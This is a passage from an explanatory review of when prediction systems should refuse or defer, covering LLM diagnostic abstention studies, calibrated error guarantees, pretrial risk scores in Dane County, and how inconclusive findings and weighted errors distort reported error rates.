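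Chan and colleagues tried to improve the model's choice of questions. Their method estimates how many diagnoses would remain plausible after the reply to each possible question, then asks the one expected to leave the fewest. With Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, this gave more accurate answers in internal medicine and pediatrics than choosing questions by the model's own probabilities. It was no better in neurology, where only 36 questions were available for calibration and the prediction sets missed the right answer too often. The test was easier than a consultation because Chan and colleagues wrote each question from a fact in the patient's record, so the patient always had an answer.

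The method uses a separate threshold for each number of questions asked, just as a clinic needs a separate threshold for retaken photographs. Chan and colleagues calibrated these thresholds on conversations in which their method did not choose the questions, so the hit rate may not hold for the conversations it produces. They leave control of the error rate to future work.

### An experiment with three choices

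Yang and Wu gave models a choice between making a diagnosis, asking for one more fact, and deferring to a clinician. They took 50 artificial patients with 49 different diseases from DDXPlus, a synthetic dataset, and showed each patient's record at four stages, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the facts. This gave 200 situations. They tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, and each situation went as follows:

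1. The model receives the available facts and a list of possible diagnoses, but no indication of how much is missing.
2. It chooses to decide, ask or defer. If it decides, it names a diagnosis.
3. If it asks, it receives a list of the remaining questions and picks one. The answer comes straight from the patient's record.
4. It must then decide or defer, without asking again.

In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two models chose different actions. Even with all the facts, they disagreed on 37 of 50 patients. Qwen asked most often. Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three quarters of the facts, and GPT deferred more often than Gemini. A hospital that switched models without changing anything else could therefore send a very different number of patients to its doctors.

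Even when given the full record, Qwen requested more information in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. These requests weren't necessarily mistakes, because Qwen hadn't been told that the record was complete, and a doctor might also want a blood test that the dataset doesn't include. But a clinic would need a rule for handling requests for data that nobody can provide.

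Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen asked useful questions. In the 105 situations where it asked and facts remained, they compared the question it chose with one picked at random from the same list. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| After one more fact | Question chosen by Qwen | Question picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 46 | 40 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 25 | 20 |
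| Deferred to a clinician | 34 | 45 |
| Error rate among diagnoses | 35% | 33% |

Qwen's own questions led to 11 more diagnoses, of which 6 were right and 5 were wrong. The questions seem to have made the model diagnose more often but not more reliably. Yang and Wu call even the increase in diagnoses inconclusive, because it is significant at the usual cut-off under only one of their two statistical methods. In 24 of the 105 situations, the randomly picked question was the same as Qwen's, which makes any difference harder to detect. In the other 81, Qwen's question led to a better outcome than the random one in 16 situations and a worse outcome in 16.

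The third option didn't help overall either. Yang and Wu ran Qwen again on the same 200 situations with only two options, deciding or abstaining.

| | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |
| Coverage | 68.5% | 54.0% |
| Error rate among diagnoses | 23.4% | 27.8% |

When Qwen could ask for more information, it made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only 2 fewer wrong ones, so a larger share of its diagnoses were wrong. The option to ask did reduce wrong diagnoses when Qwen had the full record, but in half of the full-record cases it asked for a fact that didn't exist and made no diagnosis. A hospital with a 5% error target couldn't rely on the model's own judgment of when to answer, whether or not the model could ask.

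These results come from 50 artificial patients, each counted four times, and the last two comparisons used only Qwen. Yang and Wu turned off GPT's extended reasoning but left Qwen and Gemini at their default settings, which could explain some of the disagreement. The dataset doesn't record which action would have been best, so the experiment can't show which model deferred most sensibly.

### When to commit during a consultation

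In an emergency, the model may have to follow a conversation it doesn't control and offer a diagnosis as soon as it has enough information. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to do this. After every two utterances, it either defers or names a diagnosis, which it can change later.

The training conversations include a final diagnosis but don't mark when it became clear. Ge and colleagues estimate this by having a model guess the diagnosis eight times at each point in the conversation. They take the earliest point from which at least three quarters of the guesses are correct at every point until the end, ignoring the opening exchanges, where a correct guess is probably luck. The small model first learns to defer before that point and to give the diagnosis after it. Further training rewards it for committing early, being right the first time, and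 staying right.

The reward for the first diagnosis is 1 if it is right and −4.5 if it is wrong, and a model that never commits gets −1.5. On these numbers alone, committing is better than never committing when the chance p of being right satisfies p − 4.5(1 − p) > −1.5, or p above about 55%. This is Chow's rule with a low threshold. The threshold may suit an ambulance crew that can correct a wrong suggestion within minutes, but it is far from ensuring a 5% error rate.

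Ge and colleagues tested the models on 60 transcripts of simulated emergencies and 69 medical interviews from examinations. They ran the larger models with extended reasoning turned off. "Good timing" in the table is the share of moments at which a model deferred when its best guess was wrong or committed when that guess was right.

| | Emergencies: first diagnosis right | Emergencies: good timing | Interviews: first diagnosis right | Interviews: good timing |
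|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted only | 10.6% | 50.3% | 15.9% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained with DoC | 76.7% | 79.3% | 51.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, prompted only | 75.0% | 75.8% | 48.8% | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted only | 82.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 56.4% |

Training taught the small model when to wait and brought it close to much larger ones. In first diagnoses for emergencies, it differed from Claude Opus 5 by about four conversations out of 60. All three stronger systems had poor timing in the interviews, so newer and larger models haven't solved this problem.

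A clinician certified as an emergency medical technician worked through the same 60 emergencies. The clinician's first diagnosis was right in 68.3% of them, compared with 75.0% for the trained model in the same run. Once the whole conversation was available, the clinician was right in 90.0% and the model in 80.0%. The clinician then rated the model's suggestions as helpful in 35 emergencies, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. These ratings come from one person who could see the correct diagnosis, but a tool that an expert considers harmful in a third of cases needs a much stricter rule for when to offer a suggestion.

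### Error guarantees for free-text answers

A hospital can put the same kind of calibrated threshold on a language model as on an image classifier. Dong and Shinnou (2026) set such a threshold in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, using a binomial upper bound like Geifman and El-Yaniv's. They sample ten answers to each question, group those that mean the same thing, and score how widely the answers spread across the groups. The system answers only when this score is below the threshold.

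They tested seven older models, including Llama-3.1-8B and several versions of Qwen2.5, on general knowledge and common-sense questions rather than medical ones. With a target error rate of 5% on the general knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 71.6% of them and got 4.2% of those wrong, compared with 11.5% when it answered everything. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 23.8%, and no threshold passed for 34 of 100 random calibration sets.

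The theorem covers a procedure that tests a fixed list of thresholds and divides the allowed failure probability among them. In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou used a less careful procedure. They tried every score in the calibration set as a threshold, each at the full failure probability, and kept the loosest one that passed, even if stricter ones had failed. A search can skip the division only if it stops at the first failure. For Vicuna-13B, with a 5% target on the common-sense questions, only 14 of 100 calibration sets gave a threshold, and the error rate with those thresholds averaged 5.5%. When thresholds pass this rarely, the ones that do are likely to have passed by luck. Even a correct guarantee allows some lucky passes, because a search that finds no threshold counts as a success.

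Free text adds another difficulty because someone has to decide whether each calibration answer is right. Dong and Shinnou count a general knowledge answer as correct if its automatic similarity score against the reference answer is at least 0.6. In medicine, two sentences that differ only in a dose or the word "not" might pass as similar. If the automatic check wrongly approved 3% of the released answers, a system certified at a 5% error rate could be wrong 8% of the time. A hospital would need doctors to grade the calibration answers, or at least a random sample of them, to find out how often the check is wrong.

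### When repeated answers agree on a mistake

Agreement between doctors is reassuring because they can make different mistakes. Suppose eight doctors independently judge whether a mole is malignant, and each is right 80% of the time. If they all agree, the odds are 4⁸ to 1, or about 65,000 to 1, that they are right.

Answers sampled from one language model are far from independent, so they can all contain the same error. Wang and colleagues studied a system that samples eight answers and, if they differ, searches the medical literature and tries again, for up to eight rounds. With Qwen3-8B, all eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 MedQA questions, 59% of the total. The unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of these, so the odds of it being right were about 6.5 to 1. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong. An agreement score can't detect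 any of these errors, because it is at its maximum for all of them. Polling several different models might help, but models trained on similar text could make the same errors.

Wang and colleagues' method, ProbeGuard, checks unanimous answers for other signs of error. It tests whether the model's eight explanations support one another, on the theory that a model repeating a mistake invents different reasons for it. It also has the model search for evidence against its own answer, then answer eight more times using that evidence. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed for only 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers, and for 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The new evidence seems to be responsible for the changes, because instructing the model to play devil's advocate without it changed no majority answers.

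ProbeGuard turns these signs into a guarantee by calibrating separate thresholds for questions with immediate agreement and questions with eventual agreement, and it refuses questions that never reach agreement. With a target error rate of 15%, it answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions, or about a third of all MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Answering every unanimous question would also have met the target, with an error rate of 13.4%, but the calibration set was too small to prove it.

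With that calibration set, ProbeGuard couldn't certify even a 10% target. It could with 875 unanimous questions for calibration, but it answered only 21.9% of the unanimous questions. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model trained for medical reasoning, answered 41.0% at the same target without the extra data. Wang and colleagues tested no larger models and used only multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show how often current frontier models give the same wrong diagnosis every time they are asked.

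As with other calibrated thresholds, new questions must come from the same population as the calibration questions. This matters a great deal here because the error rate among Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers ranged from 13.4% to 79.0% depending on the question set. When Wang and colleagues pooled calibration questions from two exam collections, ProbeGuard couldn't certify any answers. Doctors might well use a language model only for their most puzzling patients, and a threshold calibrated on routine questions would then let through far more errors than the hospital had agreed to.

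## Refusal in judicial prediction

What counts as a correct prediction is less clear in court than in medicine. A clinic can usually find out eventually which disease a patient had, but court records only partly measure what a judge wants to know. When the system refuses to predict, the judge must still rule, often the same day.

### Predicting what a defendant will do

Most risk scores for courts predict a person's conduct. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Dane County in Wisconsin uses at bail hearings, gives separate scores for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. It calculates them from the defendant's age and criminal history, without using race or gender.

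A missed court date is easy to record, but it doesn't always mean that the defendant ran away. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County man with several misdemeanour charges whose bail decision was a "close call" for the court commissioner, the official who runs these hearings. The PSA recommended release, the commissioner agreed, and the man came to court two months later. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* reports that he then missed his final hearing, at 10 a.m., because he thought it was in the afternoon. He arrived later that day, and the court dropped its plan to issue a warrant. Whether the PSA was right about him depends on whether the court's records count this as a missed court date.

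Arrests are a poorer label, because police arrest only some of the people who commit crimes and also arrest some who don't. Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants and 200 of them commit a crime. Police arrest 100 of the 200, along with 20 people who committed no crime. A program that predicted every arrest correctly would still be wrong about who committed a crime in 120 cases, or 12%. If it were wrong about arrests 5% of the time, its error rate for crimes could be anywhere from 7% to 17%. Keeping the error rate for arrests within a set limit therefore doesn't guarantee that the error rate for crimes will be within that limit.

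In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) used arrests rather than convictions as the label because most criminal cases in the United States end in a negotiated guilty plea, so a conviction reflects bargaining as well as conduct. They predicted only arrests for violent crimes, which are usually the court's main concern, and ignored earlier arrests for minor offences because those depend heavily on police discretion.

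A judge deciding on bail also needs to know what the defendant would do if released, but courts have records of this only for defendants they released.

### Predicting how a court will rule

Other programs try to predict the ruling itself, a long-standing effort for the US Supreme Court and a more recent one for the European Court of Human Rights. These courts publish their rulings, so the labels are exact. High accuracy can still mean little. The Supreme Court reverses the lower court in most of the cases it decides, so a program that always predicted reversal would usually be right. Early programs for the European court classified its published judgments, in which the court had written up the facts in light of its decision. That is easier than forecasting a ruling from the parties' filings.

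A past ruling shows what a court decided, but the decision may have been wrong. This hardly matters to a company deciding whether to settle, because it wants to predict what the court will do. But it matters a great deal if the program advises the judge, because a program with an error rate of 5% would agree with earlier judges 95% of the time, including on their mistakes.

The predictions can also change the labels, because judges who see them may rule differently. Suppose a program forecasts 1,000 rulings, and judges working alone would rule differently in 100 of these cases, an error rate of 10%. If the judges see the forecasts and follow them in 50 of those 100 cases, the measured error rate falls to 5%, although the program is no better than before. SafePredict would respond by releasing more predictions. Its validity theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that showing a prediction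 to someone doesn't affect whether the prediction is right.

The effect of a refusal depends on the user. A company that gets no forecast can ask a lawyer or settle to avoid the uncertainty, but a judge can do neither.

### What a judge can do without a prediction

When the model refuses a case, the simplest response is for the judge to decide without a score. This is a limited change, because the judge makes the decision even when there is a score. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that the county's commissioners don't have to follow the PSA's recommendations.

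The judge could also ask for a fuller report, the equivalent of a data request in a clinic. This is more realistic for a parole board, which can look at a prisoner's work history, than for a magistrate at an arraignment, where a defendant first hears the charges. Berk and colleagues note that the magistrate has little beyond the criminal record and the current charges. Some information may also be missing on purpose. Berk and colleagues used 21 of about 70 possible predictors. They left out employment, marital status, juvenile records and postcode, among others, because people with a stake in the system objected to them or feared bias. A judge who asked for more information after a refusal could easily receive facts that the designers had kept out of the program.

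The third possibility is an adjournment. An arraignment is supposed to take place within 48 hours of arrest, and a defendant may have to wait in jail for a decision. In terms of Pauker and Kassirer's testing thresholds, the harm of the test is then a day or more of detention for someone the court might have released at once.

### Undecided forecasts at arraignment

Work by Berk and colleagues shows how often this might happen. They took a random sample of 300,000 people whom a court in a large American city had released after arraignment, and trained a program to predict whether police would arrest each of them for a violent crime within 21 months. They counted missing a future violent arrest as about eight times as bad as wrongly predicting one, following what they took to be common priorities. The table gives the results for White defendants in the test data.

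| Forecast | Defendants | Violent arrest within 21 months | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violent arrest | 33,157 | 1,527 | 4.6% |
| Violent arrest | 13,221 | 1,975 | 85.1% |

The program was wrong for 27.5% of these defendants. Predicting "no violent arrest" for everyone would have been wrong for only 7.5%. The program does worse by this measure because the eight-to-one weighting makes it predict violence on even slight signs of danger.

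A court with a 5% error target could meet it here by issuing every reassuring forecast and refusing all other cases. It would answer 71% of cases, with an error rate of 4.6%. But the refusals would no longer be neutral, because about 15% of the refused defendants had a later violent arrest, compared with 4.6% of the others. A judge who understood the system would know that a refused defendant was about three times as likely to have one. Each refusal would then amount to a warning, and about 85% of those warnings would be wrong.

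Berk and colleagues used conformal prediction sets instead, with a hit rate of 95%. For White defendants, 58% of the sets contained only "no violent arrest", 3% contained only "violent arrest", and 39% contained both, so the program didn't predict a single outcome. For Black defendants, after an adjustment meant to make the program treat them like White defendants, 43% of the sets contained both.

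As with prediction sets for patients, all the misses occur among the single forecasts. If the sets missed exactly 5% of White defendants, the error rate among the 61% with a single forecast was about 8.2%, slightly worse than predicting "no violent arrest" for everyone. Sets containing only "no violent arrest" are the more confident part of a group of forecasts with a 4.6% error rate, so they can account for at most about 2.7 of the 5 percentage points. The remaining points, at least 2.3 or so, must come from the 3% of defendants whose sets contained only "violent arrest", so most of those sets were probably wrong.

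An earlier paper on the same kind of data, *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (Berk and Kuchibhotla, 2020), claimed valid probability guarantees that the outcome forecast for an individual is the true one. A judge could easily, and wrongly, read this as a promise that a forecast of violence has a 95% chance of being right.

For the undecided cases, Berk and colleagues suggest that the court might withhold its decision until it has more information. They think everyone might accept this, but it would be bad for most of the defendants if they had to wait in jail. Only 7.5% of White defendants in the test data had a later violent arrest. Even if all of them were among the undecided 39%, four out of five people held for further inquiries would have had no such arrest.

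### Prediction sets for people on probation

Probation offers a more natural way to respond to a refusal. A person on probation serves the sentence outside prison under supervision, which can be as light as a monthly visit to an electronic kiosk or as strict as home detention with frequent drug tests. In 2007, a large American probation department began using a machine-learning forecast to decide how closely to supervise each person.

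The department first tested whether it could safely reduce supervision for people forecast to be low risk. It randomly assigned 1,559 of them to standard or light supervision. Officers providing light supervision handled about 400 people each instead of 150, and office visits fell from 4.5 to 2.4 a year. Arrest rates were effectively the same in both groups. If the program refused to make a forecast, the department could therefore keep the person on standard supervision, which would take some officers' time but wouldn't make anyone wait in jail.

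In *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021) studied how often that would happen. They used records of 102,555 people who began probation between 2009 and 2013, half for training and half for testing. The program predicted one of three outcomes over two years: no arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, or an arrest for a violent crime. It was wrong in 19% of its forecasts of no arrest, 47% of its forecasts of an arrest for a nonviolent crime, and 69% of its forecasts of an arrest for a violent crime.

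The method builds a prediction set by scoring each outcome. An outcome's score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all less likely outcomes. Suppose the program gives someone a 60% chance of no arrest, a 25% chance of a nonviolent arrest and a 15% chance of a violent one. The scores are 1.00, 0.40 and 0.15. The set contains every outcome whose score reaches a threshold chosen on past cases. For a hit rate of 70%, the threshold was 0.60, so this person's set contains only "no arrest". For a hit rate of 95%, it was 0.26, so the set also contains "nonviolent arrest".

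| Program's most likely outcome | One-outcome sets, 70% hit rate | One-outcome sets, 95% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 83.5% | 0% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 72.0% | 0% |
| Violent arrest | 62.4% | 0% |

At a 95% hit rate, the program narrowed its forecast to one outcome for none of the 51,277 people in the test data. At 70%, it did so for about three quarters of them, but the error rate for those forecasts could be as high as 40%. A second version, with a separate threshold for each of the three forecasts, did slightly better at 95%. It gave a single outcome for 20% of the people it predicted would have no arrest, or about 9% of everyone.

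A set with two outcomes can still be useful. If the department mainly wants to prevent violence, a set that contains "no arrest" and "nonviolent arrest" may be enough to justify light supervision. Counting every set with more than one outcome as a refusal would discard this information. A set's usefulness depends largely on which outcome it leaves out, but Kuchibhotla and Berk report only the sizes of the sets.

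They describe their work as a proof of concept and say they don't yet know whether decision makers in criminal justice will accept such methods. The arraignment study also used past records. Neither study describes a court that relies on a predictor with a guaranteed error rate, nor do Kocak and colleagues.

### Refusing when retrained models disagree

A program's forecast for a particular defendant may depend on which past cases happened to be in its training data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this by retraining the same kind of model many times. They draw 101 random samples from the training data, train a model on each, and count how many predict that the person will reoffend. *Self-consistency* is the chance that two of these models, picked at random, agree:

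self-consistency = 1 − 2 · B₀ · B₁ / [B · (B − 1)],

where B is the number of models, B₀ is the number that predict "will not reoffend" and B₁ is the number that predict "will reoffend". It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. The system refuses when self-consistency falls below a chosen level and otherwise gives the majority's prediction. At the level of 0.75 that Cooper and colleagues used, at least 87 of the 101 models have to agree.

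One test used COMPAS, a public dataset on reoffending that researchers often use to study fairness. The random forest models split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of the people in it. For those people, a court that used any one of the models would in effect have been tossing a coin. The system would have refused almost half of the cases at the 0.75 level.

With logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, refusing some cases lowered the share of people wrongly flagged as future reoffenders from 13–15% to 8–11%, depending on race. The method also picked out likely errors in a dataset about people's incomes, where the average error rate was about 40% among refused cases and 8% among answered ones. A single model without refusals had an average error rate of 17% on the same dataset.

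Cooper and colleagues also tested a version that refuses fewer cases. It replaces each of the 101 models with a group of models that vote, which makes the predictions more stable, then checks whether the groups agree. More people get a prediction, but more of those predictions are wrong.

A court couldn't use the 0.75 level to guarantee an error rate, because all 101 models can agree and be wrong, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. A language model that repeats one mistaken diagnosis eight times has the same weakness. The 101 models all learn from the same arrest records, so if police patrol one neighbourhood more than another, every model will learn that pattern. Agreement does show that the prediction doesn't depend on which training sample happened to be drawn, which a defendant is surely entitled to expect.

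### A trial that withheld a risk score at random

There is good evidence on what happens when a court gets no score, because Dane County withheld the PSA from everyone in a randomly selected half of its bail hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In the other hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides could see it. The *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report*, from the A2J Lab, a Harvard research group that studies access to justice, describes the design.

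*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The commissioner could release a defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. A fixed formula uses the PSA's scores to recommend one or the other. The percentages in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
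|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Commissioner demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail demanded when recommended | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail demanded when not recommended | 15% | 11% |

Seeing the score made the commissioner follow it somewhat more often, both in imposing cash bail and in not imposing it. These effects cancelled out, so the commissioner used cash bail about as often as without the score.

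Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether the score improved decisions despite the problem of selective labels. They count cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well on a signature bond, which nobody can observe once the court has demanded cash. Random assignment still lets them estimate how many mistakes the score prevents, without knowing the total with or without it. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the commissioner gives signature bonds to 750, of whom 600 behave well and 150 don't. With the score, 760 get signature bonds, of whom 615 behave well and 145 don't. Because the halves were assigned at random, about the same number of defendants in each would have behaved well on a signature bond. With the score, 15 more of them got one, so 15 fewer faced cash bail unnecessarily. The commissioner also gave 5 fewer signature bonds to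 defendants who didn't behave well, so the score prevented 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases.

In the real data, the score made no significant difference to the number of mistakes for any of the three outcomes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) had already found little overall effect on decisions in preliminary data from the same trial. It also suggests that the recommendations are too severe unless the county puts great weight on preventing missed hearings and new crimes.

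The comparison relies on the score affecting defendants only through the commissioner's decision. Defence lawyers also had access to the score, and a lawyer who saw a high one might have warned the client to be careful, which would break this assumption. The effect is probably small.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then estimated how the formula would have done alone. The trial allows only a range, because the formula would have released some people the commissioner required to post cash bail. These were only 7% to 9% of cases, so the range was narrow enough to be useful. The formula alone would have recommended cash bail for many more people who would have behaved well. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher than the commissioner's for new violent crime. A large language model used in place of the commissioner also did worse.

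The formula's higher error rate counts less against it than it may seem to, because the formula recommends cash bail more often than the commissioner does. Only about 5% of the cases led to a new violent crime. If that is the outcome that counts, a formula that recommends cash bail for 36% of defendants must be wrong about at least 31% or so, and a commissioner who demands it from 25% must be wrong about at least 20% or so. When the outcome is rare and both kinds of mistake count equally, the harsher of the two will nearly always make more errors. A court that thought one violent crime was as bad as ten unnecessary demands for cash might rank them differently, and the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues allows for such weights.

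The 943 hearings without a score were in effect random refusals. The commissioner's decisions were not measurably worse without the score, so this court would have gained little from a guarantee about the score's error rate. The trial doesn't show what would happen if the system withheld only its doubtful scores. Those might be the ones that mislead a commissioner, and withholding them might make the remaining scores more useful.

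Ben-Michael and colleagues also derive a rule for when to show the score, which comes closer to what a judge needs than a target error rate does. It compares decisions with and without the score for each kind of defendant, and withholds the score where the commissioner does better alone. The rule could therefore withhold a very accurate score that adds nothing to what the commissioner already knows, and show a mediocre one in cases where the commissioner does badly. A second rule has the court follow the recommendation only in cases where doing so would still be better under the least favourable assumption about the people whose conduct nobody observed.

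Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results, from one county and one risk score, as an illustration of their method, but the results are consistent with the wider literature. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Dane County planned to supply the score for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020. The county's justice council did not hear the trial's findings until four years later.

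### Random refusal and equal treatment

Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, but SafePredict's random refusals can prevent this. A judge may see a reassuring score for one defendant and no score for another with the same charges and record. If the score would have persuaded the judge to release the second defendant, that person goes to jail because SafePredict randomly refused the case.

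A defendant's chance of getting a score also depends on how accurate the program was for earlier defendants. If several people with low-risk scores missed their hearings last month, this month's defendants are less likely to get a score. A defendant could reasonably object that other people's conduct should not affect their case.

A fixed threshold on the case itself avoids both problems. The same program gives everyone with the same file the same score, and the system releases either all of those scores or none. The court can also give a reason for each refusal, such as two outcomes having almost the same probability. However, a fixed threshold lacks SafePredict's guarantee for changing data, which could matter after a new bail law, for example. Adding SafePredict on top of the threshold, as Kocak and colleagues recommend, makes refusal random again for everyone whose score passes the threshold.

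The results of Cooper and colleagues somewhat weaken the case for a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold treats identical files alike once the court has installed a particular model, but the model itself depends partly on chance. For nearly a quarter of the people in the COMPAS dataset, a different random sample of training cases could have reversed the prediction. Two counties that bought models trained in the same way on different samples might therefore treat identical defendants differently. The sampling happens once, before anyone comes to court, and no defendant can see it. It may still be fairer than a daily draw because the county applies the same model to everyone.

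Courts accept some randomness. Many assign cases to judges by lot, and Dane County drew lots for two and a half years to decide which hearings would have a score. The county had a good reason, which was to learn whether the score worked, and the trial had an end date. SafePredict's draw also has a purpose, because without it the errors could fall on exactly the cases the system answers. But the draw would continue for as long as the court used the system. How unfair it is depends on how much the score influences decisions. In Dane County the influence was slight, so a random refusal would have harmed few defendants, but a score with so little influence hardly justifies an elaborate guarantee on its error rate.

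A court could reduce the inequality by making one draw for a whole day. Defendants who appeared on the same day would then either all have a score or all have none, though their treatment would still depend on the day they were arrested. SafePredict allows any loss between 0 and 1, so each day can count as one round whose loss is the share of that day's predictions that were wrong. If every day has the same number of defendants, the guarantee carries over but is much weaker because there are fewer rounds. With 20 defendants a day, 10,000 answers take only 500 rounds, and the allowed excess over the target error rate rises from 1.6 percentage points to about 7.

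### When forensic examiners refuse

Courts already hear from human experts who refuse some cases. A firearms examiner who compares the marks on two cartridge cases can report that they came from the same gun, that they came from different guns, or that the comparison is *inconclusive*. In tests with known answers, the examiners' error rate depends heavily on how the organisers count inconclusive findings.

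Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly say "different" for 640 pairs, wrongly say "same" for 10, and call 350 inconclusive.

| How the 350 inconclusive findings count | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| As correct | 10 / 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 10 / 650 | 1.5% |
| As errors | 360 / 1,000 | 36.0% |

A prosecutor could cite the same test to tell the jury that examiners are wrong 1% of the time as a defence lawyer could to say 36%. The middle row uses SafePredict's definition, errors divided by answered cases. The first row is misleading because refusing an easy pair leaves the rate unchanged, while refusing a hard pair that the examiner might have got wrong lowers it. An examiner who called all 1,000 pairs inconclusive would have an error rate of 0%.

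Leaving refusals out of the calculation doesn't solve the problem if examiners refuse more often in tests than at work, which they have good reason to do if they know mistakes will count against them. Suppose that in real investigations the same examiners gave a definite answer for 100 of the 350 pairs they refused in the test, and got 20 of those wrong. They would then make 30 errors in 750 answers, a rate of 4%, compared with 1.5% in the test. A program with a fixed threshold avoids this problem because it treats tests and real cases the same way, but a person who can override its refusals might reintroduce it.

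An inconclusive finding is also evidence. Suppose the examiners also compare 1,000 pairs that came from the same gun, and call only 15 of them inconclusive. The finding is then about 23 times as common for different guns as for the same gun. A jury that takes "inconclusive" to mean "no evidence either way" would overlook evidence that strongly favours the defendant. At arraignment, a refusal from a system that released only reassuring forecasts would instead count against the defendant. In both situations, the court can interpret a refusal only if it knows how often the expert or program refuses cases of each kind.

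## What one average error rate hides

A target error rate of 5% sets no separate limit on each kind of error. A missed cancer counts the same as a false alarm, and a defendant wrongly released counts the same as one wrongly detained. The rate is also an average over everyone who gets a prediction, so a small group can have a much higher error rate than the rest.

### Missed disease and false alarms

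Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 20 of them (2%) have the disease. One program calls everyone healthy. Another flags 18 of the 20 sick people, along with 60 healthy ones.

| | Missed disease | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everyone healthy | 20 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Flags 78 people | 2 | 60 | 6.2% |

With a 5% target, SafePredict would release nearly all of the first program's predictions, though that program finds no one, and would eventually refuse nearly all of the second program's.

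Courts have the same problem. Suppose two programs each advise on 1,000 defendants and get 50 wrong. The first recommends releasing 45 people who go on to commit a crime and detaining 5 who would not have. The second program reverses those numbers. Both have an error rate of 5%, but the second wrongly recommends detention nine times as often.

Refusing the least confident cases doesn't necessarily help. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to recognise abnormalities in images from inside the digestive tract. To imitate a change of equipment, they trained the networks on 837 images of one resolution and tested them on 5,909 images of other resolutions. The system averaged the five networks' outputs and answered only the 25% of images with the lowest entropy.

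| | All images answered | Surest 25% answered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.3% | 85.2% |
| Specificity | 84.5% | 98.5% |
| Sensitivity | 46.1% | 61.1% |

Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy mainly to specificity. Elsewhere they give slightly different values for all images (87.4% and 41.7%), but this makes little difference.

These figures imply that the system got about 220 of its roughly 1,480 answers wrong, and that about 205 of those errors were missed abnormalities. About 18% of its "normal" answers were wrong, compared with 4% of its "abnormal" ones. Such a high error rate among the "normal" answers the system was surest of makes it hard to accept Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues' conclusion that abstention reliably picks out normal cases. Even if experts perfectly read the three quarters of the images the system declined to classify, about 8% of all the abnormal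 images would still go undetected.

The test was harsh, with few training images. When training and test images came from the same random mix, the 25% of answers with the highest confidence contained no errors. But a hospital needs refusals most when its images change, and in that case most of the errors that remained after refusals were of the more dangerous kind.

### Weighting errors by their harm

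SafePredict can treat some errors as worse than others, because Kocak and colleagues assume only that each loss is between 0 and 1. A hospital that considers a missed disease ten times as bad as a false alarm can assign them losses of 1 and 0.1. In the screening example, the average loss is then 0.020 for the program that calls everyone healthy and 0.008 for the program that flags 78 people. With a target of 0.01, SafePredict would eventually refuse the first program's predictions and release the second's. At this target, it takes 99 correct predictions to offset a missed disease and 9 to offset a false alarm.

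The target is then an average loss rather than an error rate. An average loss of 0.01 allows 10 missed diseases per 1,000 answers, 100 false alarms, or some mixture. The guarantee also becomes weaker relative to the target. After 10,000 expected answers, the theorem still allows the average loss to exceed the target by up to 0.016 in the worst case, before allowing for the doubling trick. This raises the limit to 0.026, which the program that calls everyone healthy would satisfy.

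Someone also has to choose the weights. Berk and colleagues counted a missed violent arrest as about eight times as bad as a false alarm, but a defence lawyer might well disagree. Using a single error rate is still a choice of weights, because it counts both errors equally.

### Separate limits for each kind of error

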